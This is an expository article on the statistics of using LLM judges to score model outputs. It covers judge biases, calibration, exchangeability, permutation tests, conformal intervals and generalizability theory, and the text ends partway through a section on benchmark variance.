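# Comparing model outputs with LLM judge scores: exchangeability, independent ground truth and the limits of calibration claims

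## LLM judges, oracle labels and the two kinds of claim

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score or compare the outputs of other models. It replaces a human rater, mostly on tasks with no answer key, such as summarising a report or replying to a customer. The practice took its present form with *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which compared GPT-4's judgments with human preferences from two sources. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions, and Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. On MT-Bench, excluding ties, GPT-4's verdicts matched human experts' votes 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time.

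LLM judges are now common. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, reviewed 3,334 papers on text generation from four language-processing conferences. Fewer than 1% used an LLM judge before 2023. In 2025, 46% used one and 43% used human evaluation, but only 16% of that year's papers reported checking the judge against people. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) notes that use has also spread to the social sciences. It has spread to industry too. In LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey of 1,340 professionals in late 2025, 53.3% of the organisations that evaluate their AI agents used LLM judges and 59.8% used human review. LangChain makes tools for building agents, so heavy users are probably overrepresented among its respondents.

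### From a verdict to a number

In one example from Zheng and colleagues, a user asks a multiple-choice question about what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, then asks for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B, a base model not trained as an assistant, answers the second question by repeating phrases about the money supply. Vicuna-13B, which is LLaMA-13B further trained on conversations, gives interest rates, inflation and employment as examples and briefly explains each.

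In pairwise judging, the judge receives the prompt with both responses and picks the better one or declares a tie. GPT-4 picked Vicuna's response over LLaMA's, citing LLaMA's repetition and lack of clear examples. In pointwise scoring, the judge receives one response at a time and gives it a mark, perhaps out of ten, or a pass or fail. LLaMA's response might get a 2 and Vicuna's an 8 in separate calls.

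A single verdict carries little information about a model, so evaluators collect verdicts on many prompts and summarise them. They average pointwise marks into a mean score. On MT-Bench, for example, GPT-4 marked both turns of all 80 questions, and the mean of those 160 marks was 2.61 for LLaMA-13B, 6.39 for Vicuna-13B and 8.99 for GPT-4 itself. Pass-or-fail verdicts give a pass rate, and pairwise verdicts give a win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins. When there are many models, a rating formula can turn the pairwise verdicts into a ranking. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) did this by applying Elo, the rating system used in chess, to 42,000 human votes, and listed the GPT-4 marks from MT-Bench alongside.

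Win rate and mean score can rank two models differently, even when each pairwise verdict agrees with the scores. For example, suppose model A scores 7 on eight prompts and 1 on the other two, while model B scores 6 on all ten. A wins 80% of the comparisons, but B has the higher mean score, 6.0 against 5.8.

### What the score stands in for

Evaluations usually test a *system*, which is a model together with its prompt and settings. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) compared five systems, which they call "policies". One was Llama 3.3 70B with a standard system prompt, and another was the same model with a modified prompt. An instruction to be thorough can change the length and tone of every response, and a judge's scores may reflect those changes as much as any difference in knowledge.

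A *judge score* is the number the judge gives a response. An *oracle label* is the measurement the evaluator would use if it were practical to collect for every response, such as a test result, an expert's rating, or what a user did next. An oracle label can still be wrong. In Landesberg and Narayan's main experiment, the judge was GPT-4.1 nano and the oracle was GPT-5, a stronger model that cost about sixteen times as much. Their results therefore show how well a cheap model's scores recover an expensive model's scores, but not whether people would agree with GPT-5.

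### Level claims and comparison claims

A level claim states the absolute quality of one system, such as "72% of this assistant's answers are correct." A comparison claim ranks two or more systems, such as "This assistant gives more correct answers than that one." A level claim needs an accurate number on the oracle's scale. A comparison claim needs only the correct order, so a judge that overrates every system by ten points doesn't affect it.

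Pass-or-fail judging shows the difference in simple arithmetic. A judge's sensitivity is the share of truly correct responses that it passes, and its specificity is the share of truly incorrect responses that it fails. Write θ for a system's true accuracy, q₁ for sensitivity and q₀ for specificity. The pass rate to expect is then

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀),

because the judge passes some correct responses rightly and some incorrect ones by mistake. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work through a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7. For that judge the formula reduces to p = 0.6θ + 0.3. A system that is right half the time gets a pass rate of 60%, and a system that is right 90% of the time gets 84%. Only at a true accuracy of 75% does the pass rate equal the accuracy. Both level claims would be wrong, and the gap between the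 systems shrinks from 40 points to 24, but the better system still comes out ahead.

The slope of 0.6 in that formula is Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. It equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, points out that the raw pass rate is unbiased only when the judge is perfect. The paper adds that the same algebra holds for win rates, where the raw figure estimates how often the judge prefers a system, which may differ from how often people do. The example ranked the two systems correctly because it assumed that the judge had the same error rates on both. Without that assumption, the worse system can get the higher score.

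Practical advice often treats comparison as the strength of LLM judges. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), for instance, recommends using judges to compare two outputs rather than to rate absolute quality. This advice is easy to misapply because the judging format and the kind of claim are separate choices. An evaluator can make a comparison claim without pairwise judging by subtracting one system's mean pointwise score from another's. And "people prefer this system to its rival 72% of the time" is a level claim, even if the evidence for it consists entirely of pairwise verdicts.

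### Biases with names

Some judge errors are scattered. Others follow a feature of the response or of the prompt, and three of these recur throughout the literature.

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour a response for its place in the prompt. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured it in 21 judges, with about 541,000 judgments across the whole study. They presented each pair in both orders and recorded how far the share of wins for one position differed from one half. The difference ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Swapping the order reveals this bias, but repeating the same call does not, because a judge that always picked the first response would be perfectly consistent. In earlier work, Zheng and colleagues counted a win only when the same response won in both positions.

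Length bias, or verbosity bias, is the tendency to favour longer responses whatever their quality. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers with reworded copies of their own lists. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each rated the padded version as better in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. More recently, Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, at most about 0.01 for any judge. But they used a single pairwise instruction, and the bias may well depend on the wording and the task. Landesberg and Narayan, who used pointwise scores, still ordered 94.4% of system pairs correctly when they adjusted for response length, compared with 91.8% when they did not.

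Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs or those of closely related models. It is hard to isolate because rewriting a response in another model's style without changing its quality is difficult. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, but they thought they had too little data to determine whether the judges showed self-preference. Code allows a cleaner check because unit tests can serve as the oracle. When GPT-4o-mini judged its own programs, Landesberg and Narayan found that the test results were 0.065 lower than its adjusted scores predicted, on a scale from 0 to 1. This kind of error is a problem for claims that compare models because it favours only one of them.

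### Two meanings of calibration

"Calibration" has two senses in this field, and papers move between them without much warning.

The older sense of calibration comes from measuring instruments. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines it in its international vocabulary as an operation in two steps. A technician first establishes how an instrument's readings relate to known standards, and then uses that relation to turn a new reading into a measurement. With an LLM judge, the labelled examples serve as the standards. If 60% of the responses scored 8 out of 10 are correct, then 8 maps to 0.6. The *calibration map* is the function that converts each judge score to an expected oracle label. An evaluator who has one can average the converted scores instead of the raw ones.

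The other sense of calibration concerns whether stated uncertainty is accurate. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, give the usual definition: among the cases to which a calibrated judge assigns a probability of 0.8, about 80% should be correct. They add that this holds for a particular population of cases and is not a fixed property of the judge. Judges tend to be overconfident, as *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) notes, and the gap can be large. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge gave the probability that response A was better for each of 490 pairs. Its probabilities between 0.6 and 0.8 averaged 0.69, but A won only 46% of those pairs. Similarly, a method's 95% intervals should contain the true value in about 95% of uses, and the share that actually do is the method's *coverage*.

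A calibration map does not guarantee good coverage. If it is fitted on a few dozen labels and then treated as exact, the resulting intervals will be far too narrow. Landesberg and Narayan measured coverage between 15% and 52% for such intervals, depending on the number of prompts and labels. A judge can also be perfectly calibrated without being useful. If 70% of all answers are correct, a judge that always outputs 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores cannot distinguish one answer from another.

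Ordering is another separate property. Afrin and Shihab prove that any strictly increasing rescaling of the scores preserves a judge's ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones, though it can make the probabilities much better or much worse. Their result concerns individual responses, and such a rescaling can still change the order of system averages. Squaring every score in the earlier example keeps the responses in the same order, but model A's average becomes 39.4 and model B's 36, so A overtakes B. A comparison of mean scores therefore depends on the spacing of the judge's scale as well as its order.

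Landesberg and Narayan provide the clearest case of a judge that ranks systems well but misestimates their average scores. They took 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, generated responses from all five systems, and repeated the analysis many times with different sample sizes and random draws. Raw judge scores put 90.9% of system pairs in the right order, but the 95% intervals around those scores contained the oracle's average in 0% of runs. The typical error was about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, much larger than the width of the intervals. More prompts would not have helped, because they narrow an interval without moving its centre towards the true value.

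The 90.9% deserves some caution. Five systems make ten pairs, and four of those pairs include a system that the researchers designed to give poor, confusing answers. If the judge got all four right every time, its accuracy on the other six was about 85%. One of those six compared a system with a rerun of itself, so there was hardly any difference to find. In practice, the systems being compared are usually close in quality, and judges do worst on such pairs. In the 2023 data of Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4's agreement with people was near 100% for models far apart in quality and about 70% for models close together.

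Labels are expensive and judge scores are nearly free, so an evaluator who has bought a few hundred labels for one system will want to reuse them for the next. The statistical case for reusing them often rests on exchangeability, the property that reordering a set of observations leaves their joint probability unchanged. Scores from different systems may not have this property. Evaluators therefore need to know which claims follow from judge scores alone and which need labels.

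## Exchangeability and the guarantees that depend on it

Observations are exchangeable when their order carries no information. For observations X₁, …, Xₙ, this means that

Discrete random variables X₁, …, Xₙ are exchangeable if P(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ) = P(X₁ = x_π(1), …, Xₙ = x_π(n)) for all values x₁, …, xₙ and every permutation π of the numbers 1 to n.

For two pass-or-fail verdicts, this requires only that "pass, then fail" be as likely as "fail, then pass".

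Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) sampling, in which every observation comes from the same distribution and none affects another. Every i.i.d. sample is exchangeable, but exchangeable observations can depend on one another. For example, if someone draws at random without replacement from a box of seven correct answers and three incorrect ones, each draw taken alone has a 70% chance of being correct. After one correct answer, the chance that the next is correct falls to six in nine. The draws are still exchangeable because every order of the ten answers is equally likely.

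Papers on LLM judges often conflate exchangeability with independence. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, assume that their labelled examples and the next case are "exchangeable (i.e., i.i.d.)". In their method, a judge shortlists several responses to a prompt, then picks one or abstains. The shortlist's guarantee requires only exchangeability, but the bound on wrong picks also requires independence because it uses the binomial distribution.

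The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that the two ideas are closely connected. Take an endless exchangeable sequence of pass-or-fail verdicts. De Finetti's theorem states that it behaves as if someone had first drawn a pass rate θ at random and then generated every verdict independently at that rate. The probability of a particular run of n verdicts with s passes is

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ dμ(θ),

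where μ is the distribution of the unknown rate. An evaluator who accepts the symmetry can therefore speak of a system's pass rate as a fixed unknown and estimate it from past verdicts. The box of ten answers falls outside the theorem because it runs out.

### Exchangeability within groups

Exchangeability can hold within each part of a data set but fail for the whole. Suppose system A answers 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones correctly, and system B answers 80% and 40%. If A's test contains 80% hard questions and B's contains 80% easy ones, A gets 58% overall and B gets 72%, although A is better on both kinds. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference* (Lindley and Novick, 1981) discusses the paradox and describes inference as a step from a population to a new individual, which exchangeability can justify. A new hard question is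 exchangeable with the other hard questions but not with the pooled set.

The weaker condition is called partial exchangeability. Reordering observations within a group doesn't change their joint distribution, but moving them between groups may. Fortini and Petrone, statisticians at Bocconi University, review both partial and full exchangeability as bases for prediction.

Groups can differ and still be exchangeable, provided that nothing known in advance indicates which is which. In 1972 the statistician Oscar Kempthorne objected to treating schools as exchangeable because records showed that they differed widely. *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes this objection and how hierarchical models now handle such cases. These models pull each group's estimate towards the overall mean, by an amount that depends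 on how much the groups vary. Kempthorne's objection still applies when the records identify particular schools as strong or weak. System names often provide similar information, since an evaluator usually knows which model is newer or larger.

### Where judge scores break the symmetry

Responses to the same prompt share its difficulty, and ignoring this makes error bars too narrow. Suppose an evaluator scores ten responses to each of 100 prompts and treats the 1,000 scores as independent. If two scores on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the mean is 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5 times what it would be if the scores were independent. The correct error bar is therefore 2.3 times as wide, and the 1,000 scores are only as informative as about 180 independent ones. The evaluator can avoid this mistake by averaging the scores for each prompt first or by resampling whole prompts.

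Adding judges doesn't remove difficulty that the judges share. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges rate eight systems' summaries of 30 documents, and estimated how uncertain each rating was. The judges tended to be uncertain about the same documents. The correlation between their uncertainty estimates averaged 0.32 to 0.38 for consistency, relevance and fluency, but only 0.10 for coherence.

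A calibration map learned on one system may not work for another if their outputs differ. If a judge favors bullet points, a correct bulleted answer from one system may get an 8 and an equally correct paragraph from another a 6. The same score then corresponds to different expected oracle labels for the two systems, and a map learned on one will give wrong estimates for the other. The self-preference that Landesberg and Narayan measured on code is an error of this kind.

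Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, found a related pattern across 55 models from Chatbot Arena. For each of eight judges, they computed Elo ratings from the judge's verdicts and subtracted the ratings based on human votes. The differences rose with model strength (correlations between 0.49 and 0.90). The judges tended to underrate weak models and overrate strong ones, so a correction learned on weak models would have the wrong sign for strong ones. They attribute the trend mainly to counting a narrow win the same as a decisive one, because position, length and self-preference biases did not explain it.

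Judges also differ in severity, which makes it unsafe to pool their scores. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 judges graded 977 Brazilian school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below, a spread of 219 points. If each graded one of two equally good classes, Llama's class would score much higher. Correlation with human scores would not have revealed the problem, because it was between 0.47 and 0.56 for all 12 judges. On a second set of essays, in English, the judges' average scores spanned 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by at most 1%.

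Ordinary error bars leave out the variation between judges. Kargi and Salinas cite the leaderboard of Arena-Hard, a benchmark that reports win rates against a fixed opponent. Gemini 2.5 won 79.0% of comparisons under one judge and 49.1% under another, and fell from second place to eighth. The stated margins were only 2 and 2.5 points because they reflect the sampling of prompts and not the choice of judge. Variance components address the separate question of how much of the total variation comes from judges, prompts and systems.

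### When the judge changes

A comparison over time assumes that the old and new scores came from the same instrument. Sunkavalli tested that assumption by scoring the same essays before and after five changes of model version. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points, and moving from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised it by 125. The smallest shift was a drop of 19 points, from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two equally good year groups would have recorded a decline of 133 points, about three-quarters of a standard deviation of the human scores.

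A constant shift is fairly easy to correct. In Sunkavalli's data, calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays removed the false decline on average, and the remaining error was within 13 points in 95% of simulated deployments. Detecting a shift usually took fewer essays. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays with both versions caught four of the five changes at least 86% of the time, but the fifth, a 19-point change, needed about 100 essays.

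Recalibration cannot correct other changes. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared adjacent versions of three open-weight models as judges of machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, although it wrote a different, specific rationale for each. No calibration map can separate proposals that the new version scores the same. Nor can any map convert old scores into new ones if the new version gives different scores to proposals that the old version scored the same.

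Between Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2, 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. Because so many scores were tied, this probably reflects lost resolution more than a change in how the model rates quality. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning partly restored the spread of 3.2's scores, raising the standard deviation from 0.31 to 0.53, but left 3.1's scores unchanged. Both versions could still distinguish good from bad when judging code reviews. An evaluator therefore has to check each combination of model, prompt and task.

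In a live product, a falling average score may mean a worse product or a stricter judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two with an anchor set, a fixed collection of human-labeled responses that the current judge rescores at regular intervals. Changes to the product cannot affect these old responses, so a change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels indicates that the judge has changed. When Gemini 3.5 Flash silently replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the method detected judge drift in all 60 runs. When a stricter scoring prompt also disturbed the product's own scores, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs.

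Li also tested the common practice of rerunning a z-test on a rolling window after every new observation. This raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed, because each extra test is another opportunity for random variation to cross the 5% threshold. Li's method instead accumulates evidence like winnings from a series of bets against "no change". If nothing has changed, the probability that the winnings ever reach the alarm level stays below a limit chosen in advance, however often the team checks.

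### The permutation test

Exchangeability can also be tested as a hypothesis. Suppose a judge scores systems A and B on the same eight prompts, and the differences (A's score minus B's) are +2, +1, +1, +3, +1, −1, +2 and +1, which total 10. If the judge's scores did not depend on which system wrote the response, swapping the names "A" and "B" on any prompt would produce equally likely data. Each swap reverses the sign of one difference, so there are 2⁸ = 256 equally likely patterns of signs.

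Of the 256 patterns, 12 give a total of at least 10 in either direction, so the p-value is 12/256, or about 4.7%. With hundreds of prompts, a computer draws a few thousand random patterns instead of listing them all. Because names are swapped only within a prompt, both sides of the comparison always include the same prompts, easy or hard. If a system gave several responses to a prompt, the evaluator has to swap all of them together.

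A small p-value is evidence that the judge scores the two systems differently, but it doesn't show why. System A may give better answers, or it may give longer ones to a judge that scores longer answers higher, and the test returns the same p-value in both cases. A large p-value may mean only that there were too few prompts.

The test can isolate the effect of changing the judge when the responses stay fixed. Sunkavalli randomly swapped the two judge versions' labels on each essay's scores, so differences in essay quality could not explain the result. To account for testing five version changes at once, Sunkavalli set the threshold using the largest shift among all five comparisons in each round of swaps. The observed shifts for all five changes exceeded the threshold at the 1% level.

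### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses exchangeability to put an interval around the estimate for a single response. In the split version, the evaluator begins with a fixed rule for predicting the oracle label, which may be the raw judge score or a calibration map fitted on other data. Next comes a fresh set of n labelled responses. The evaluator computes the absolute residual for each, meaning the distance between the oracle label and the prediction, and sorts these from smallest to largest. The threshold q is the residual at position

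k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where α is the acceptable miss rate and the brackets mean rounding up. For a new response with prediction ŷ, the interval runs from ŷ − q to ŷ + q.

If the new response is exchangeable with the labelled ones, the interval contains its oracle label y with probability

1 − α ≤ P(ŷ − q ≤ y ≤ ŷ + q) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The upper limit also requires that no two residuals be equal. Among n + 1 exchangeable residuals, the new one is equally likely to have any rank, so it is among the k smallest with probability k/(n + 1). This holds even if the judge is poor, but the residuals will then be large and the intervals wide.

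For example, suppose an evaluator has 99 responses from system A, labelled on a scale from 0 to 1, and wants 90% coverage. The threshold is the 90th smallest residual, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that residual is 0.12, a new response from A with a prediction of 0.70 gets an interval from 0.58 to 0.82. The 90% is an average over possible labelled samples. With 99 labels, the coverage of a particular threshold typically differs from that average by about three percentage points.

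Now the evaluator applies the same threshold of 0.12 to system B, whose style misleads the judge more often. If 30% of B's residuals exceed it, the intervals cover only 70% of B's oracle labels. More labels from A would make the threshold estimate more precise but leave B's coverage at about 70%.

Labelling a mixture of both systems doesn't fully solve the problem. The guarantee is *marginal*, meaning that it applies to the mixture as a whole, however the misses are split between the systems. A threshold fitted to an equal mixture might cover 98% of A's labels and 82% of B's, which averages to the required 90%. An interval that contains 90% of individual labels is also not a confidence interval for a system's average quality, so it does not by itself support a level claim.

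### Conformal intervals for LLM judges

*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) was the first study to apply conformal prediction to judges' ratings. It tested nine conformal methods on three judges, aiming for intervals that contain 90% of human ratings. The preferred method, R2CCP, learns to predict the human rating from the probabilities that the judge assigns to each possible score. On news summaries, its intervals contained between 89.4% and 90.9% of human ratings. They were 0.6 to 2.6 points wide on a scale from 1 to 5, depending on the judge and which quality it was rating.

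Coverage was lower on reasoning tasks, at 84% to 88% for R2CCP and as low as 69% for another method. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the data sets, with about 200 examples each, were too small. But the guarantee for split conformal prediction holds at any sample size if the evaluator fixes the prediction rule before using the calibration labels. Fitting the rule and the threshold to the same few labels would remove that guarantee, and may have contributed to the low coverage. Rounding the intervals to ratings that people can give brought most of the results closer to the target. Liu (2026), in *Robust Conformal Consensus*, combined intervals from several judges and also found that coverage was harder to achieve on reasoning.

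Liu assumes that data from different judges are exchangeable, which is hard to reconcile with Sunkavalli's severity results. But the coverage theorem for the combined interval doesn't depend on that assumption. It treats the whole panel as one fixed prediction rule and requires only that the labelled items be exchangeable with the new item.

Good coverage can also come from intervals that are too wide to use. Gupta and Kumar reached the 90% target for all 16 combinations of four judges and four criteria, but GPT-4o mini's fluency intervals contained an average of 4.99 of the five possible ratings. Gupta and Kumar conclude that the judges cannot reliably grade fluency. Sheng and colleagues obtained fluency intervals only about 0.9 points wide with the same judge on the same collection of summaries.

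A likely reason is that Gupta and Kumar centred their intervals on the judge's raw score, while Sheng and colleagues first learned to predict the human rating. In Sheng and colleagues' study, GPT-4o mini's raw fluency scores were about two points away from the human average. If an error of that size isn't corrected, the interval has to be wide in both directions, even if the error is nearly constant. Most of the summaries were fluent and their ratings were easy to guess, so the narrow intervals don't prove that the judge can tell more fluent summaries from less fluent ones either.

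The same trade-off applies to judges of images and text. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested three such judges on 5,717 responses. R2CCP's intervals covered 89% to 90% of the human ratings, but they were about 3 points wide on a scale that spans only 4 points. For one judge, the average width ranged from 2.08 for questions about aesthetics to 3.50 for infographics. Some judges ranked responses fairly well on tasks where their intervals were nearly useless, so the gap between comparison claims and level claims also appears for individual responses.

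These studies split their data into calibration and test sets at random, which makes the two sets exchangeable and gives them the same mix of tasks and systems. The reported coverage therefore does not show whether coverage would hold for a new system.

Kargi and Salinas came closer to that question by treating each model as one observation. In each trial, they used 27 of the 55 models to set the threshold and tested it on the other 28. Each interval was for a model's human Elo rating, which reflects the quality of the whole system. Coverage was between 92% and 96% after they replaced plain wins and losses with estimated win probabilities. The typical interval was 74 to 143 Elo points wide, depending on the judge. A gap of 75 points corresponds to an expected win rate of about 61%, so these intervals can separate strong models from weak ones but not models of similar strength. The guarantee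 assumes that the next model resembles a random draw from the existing pool, and Kargi and Salinas warn that a new model family or a later period may violate this assumption.

### Coverage under shifted populations

When the population changes, coverage can fall by no more than a term tied to the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two populations. *C-GRPO* (2026), which uses conformal thresholds in training language models, includes this general bound. In the invented example, the event "residual above 0.12" has a probability of 10% for A and 30% for B, so the distance is at least 0.2, which matches the 20-point loss. An evaluator cannot compute the 0.2 figure without labels from B.

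Weighting can recover coverage in some cases. If coding questions make up twice as large a share of B's prompts as of A's, the evaluator counts each labelled coding response twice as heavily when setting the threshold. *Range-GRPO* (2026) uses a version of this during training, because every update to a model moves its responses further from the ones that people labelled. Weighting assumes that only the mix of cases has changed, and that the relation between the judge's input and the oracle label stays the same within each kind of case. This assumption fails for a system whose style misleads the judge.

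Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *CS-WCP*, used conformal prediction to predict whether a judge's verdict was correct, so a prediction set could contain "correct", "incorrect" or both. They calibrated eight judges on one type of task and tested them on another, in 336 combinations. With a 90% coverage target, ordinary conformal prediction averaged 88.2% and fell below 90% in 128 combinations. Their method groups similar cases, weights the groups, and widens the sets to allow for uncertainty about the weights. It averaged 96.2% and fell below 90% in 48 combinations.

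The extra coverage came mostly from including both possible answers in a set. The sets contained an average of 1.87 answers, so at least 87% of them contained both. Tuning a simpler weighted method with 60 labels from the new task raised coverage to 98.4% and cut the shortfalls to 11, but the average set size rose to 1.92.

Shihab and Afrin also prove that little improvement is possible without labels or further assumptions. If the relation between inputs and correct answers can change in any way, a method that guarantees 90% coverage must return at least 1.8 of the two possible answers on average. A rule that ignores the judge can match this minimum by returning both answers 90% of the time and neither otherwise.

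An evaluator with labels from each group can set a separate threshold for each. Kumar and colleagues did this for easy, medium and hard tasks, which narrowed the intervals on easy tasks and improved coverage on hard ones. Using systems as the groups would guarantee 90% coverage for each system, as long as its new responses were exchangeable with its labelled ones. This requires at least nine labels per system, because with eight the threshold would have to be the ninth smallest residual, which doesn't exist. With exactly nine, the threshold is the largest residual, so a single unusual response can make every interval for that system very wide.

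## How much of a judge score reflects the system being judged

A system's average score depends on the quality of its responses, but also on the evaluator's choice of prompts, which model did the judging and random variation between judging calls. Generalizability theory estimates how much each contributes. Educational researchers developed it for exams marked by human raters, and several studies in 2026 applied it to LLM judges.

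*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) shows why the sources need separating. Five models answered the MT-Bench questions, and the same five then marked all the answers out of ten. With Gemini 3 Flash as judge, Gemini averaged 9.88 and Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 7.16. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge, they averaged 8.68 and 5.99. Claude scored both about 1.2 points lower than Gemini did, so the gap between them hardly changed (2.72 points against 2.69). But the gap disappeared with Qwen as judge, when both averaged 8.02.

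Gemini and Claude differ here mainly in severity. Qwen treats one particular system differently, and this is a system-by-judge interaction.

### Splitting a score into parts

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, writes the score that judge j gives to system s on item i in run r as

Xₛᵢⱼᵣ = μ + νₛ + νᵢ + νⱼ + νₛᵢ + νₛⱼ + νᵢⱼ + νₛᵢⱼ + νᵣ.

An item is one prompt in the benchmark, and μ is the average of all scores. Every other term is a departure from that average, and each has its own variance. To estimate these variances, an evaluator has every judge score every system on every item at least twice. With a single run, noise between runs cannot be separated from the three-way interaction between judge, system and item.

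The table gives invented round figures for scores on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Source | What it means | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| System (σ²ₛ) | One system is better overall | 0.10 |
| Item (σ²ᵢ) | A question is hard for every system | 0.40 |
| Judge (σ²ⱼ) | A judge is strict with every system | 0.20 |
| System × item (σ²ₛᵢ) | A system is unusually good at algebra | 0.30 |
| System × judge (σ²ₛⱼ) | A judge favours one system's style | 0.05 |
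| Item × judge (σ²ᵢⱼ) | A judge is strict on coding questions | 0.10 |
| System × item × judge (σ²ₛᵢⱼ) | A judge misreads one system's answer | 0.20 |
| Run (σ²ₑ) | The same call returns a different score | 0.10 |

The variances add up to 1.45, so differences between systems account for about 7% of the variation in single scores. Averaging reduces the other parts, but not all at the same rate.

### Relative and absolute error

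Suppose an evaluator averages each system's scores over nᵢ items, nⱼ judges and nᵣ runs, and then subtracts system B's average from system A's. If both systems answered the same items and faced the same judges, then μ, the item effects, the judge effects and the item-by-judge effects appear in both averages and cancel. Hard questions and strict judges pull both systems down equally. What remains is the true difference between the systems, plus the terms that involve a particular system. The variance that these terms add to each system's average is the *relative error*:

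relative error = σ²ₛᵢ/nᵢ + σ²ₛⱼ/nⱼ + σ²ₛᵢⱼ/(nᵢnⱼ) + σ²ₑ/(nᵢnⱼnᵣ).

A level claim concerns one system alone, so nothing cancels. Its *absolute error* is larger:

absolute error = relative error + σ²ᵢ/nᵢ + σ²ⱼ/nⱼ + σ²ᵢⱼ/(nᵢnⱼ).

Each kind of error has its own reliability coefficient. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, recommends the generalizability coefficient for rankings and the dependability coefficient for levels. The generalizability coefficient is σ²ₛ divided by the sum of σ²ₛ and the relative error, and the dependability coefficient uses the absolute error instead. Both equal 1 when the averages contain no error and approach 0 as error grows relative to the differences between systems.

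With the figures in the table, one judge scoring 50 items once gives a relative error of 0.062 and an absolute error of 0.272. The generalizability coefficient is therefore 0.62, but the dependability coefficient is only 0.27. Absolute error is higher almost entirely because it includes the judge's severity, which adds 0.20 no matter how many items the judge scores.

The cancellation fails if different judges score the two systems. Even the dependability coefficient does not capture leniency common to all judges, because that leniency is part of μ. "Absolute" here refers to the average score that such judges would give, which may be far from the oracle's.

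Essay marking shows how much a judge's severity can affect score levels. In Sunkavalli's data, where essays take the place of systems, differences between essays on the same topic accounted for 56.7% of the variance in scores, judge severity for 16.7% and judge-by-essay interaction for 14.3%. Of all the essays, 56% passed under the human scores but failed under Amazon's Nova Lite, with a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000.

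### The single-judge ceiling

With one judge, nⱼ is 1. As the number of items grows, every term of the relative error shrinks towards zero except σ²ₛⱼ, which has no nᵢ beneath it. The generalizability coefficient therefore tends to

σ²ₛ / (σ²ₛ + σ²ₛⱼ).

In the example, the ceiling for one judge is 0.10/0.15, or 0.67. With one judge, the coefficient is 0.62 on 50 items, and adding 4,950 more items raises it by less than 0.05. Adding a second judge on the original 50 items raises it to 0.75, above the one-judge ceiling. Four judges bring it to 0.83, above the 0.8 that researchers conventionally treat as adequate.

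The ceiling depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. If the claim is that capable judges in general prefer A, the judge is a sample of one from a larger population, and its peculiar preferences are error. If the claim is only that GPT-4 prefers A, which is less than most leaderboard readers want to know, those preferences are part of what the evaluator is measuring. The interaction then counts as signal, and adding items does bring the coefficient close to 1. In Kishore's simulated example, treating three judge models as the only ones of interest raised the coefficient from 0.93 to 0.98.

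### Ceilings on real benchmarks

Anand measured these variances with about 350,000 judgments. The 42 systems were 14 models, each with three prompt configurations. Nine judges each scored every response three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The items came from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval 2 (a benchmark of general instructions), and a set that Anand used a judge outside the panel to select because systems' scores on it varied widely. The systems tested on this last set differed slightly from the 42.

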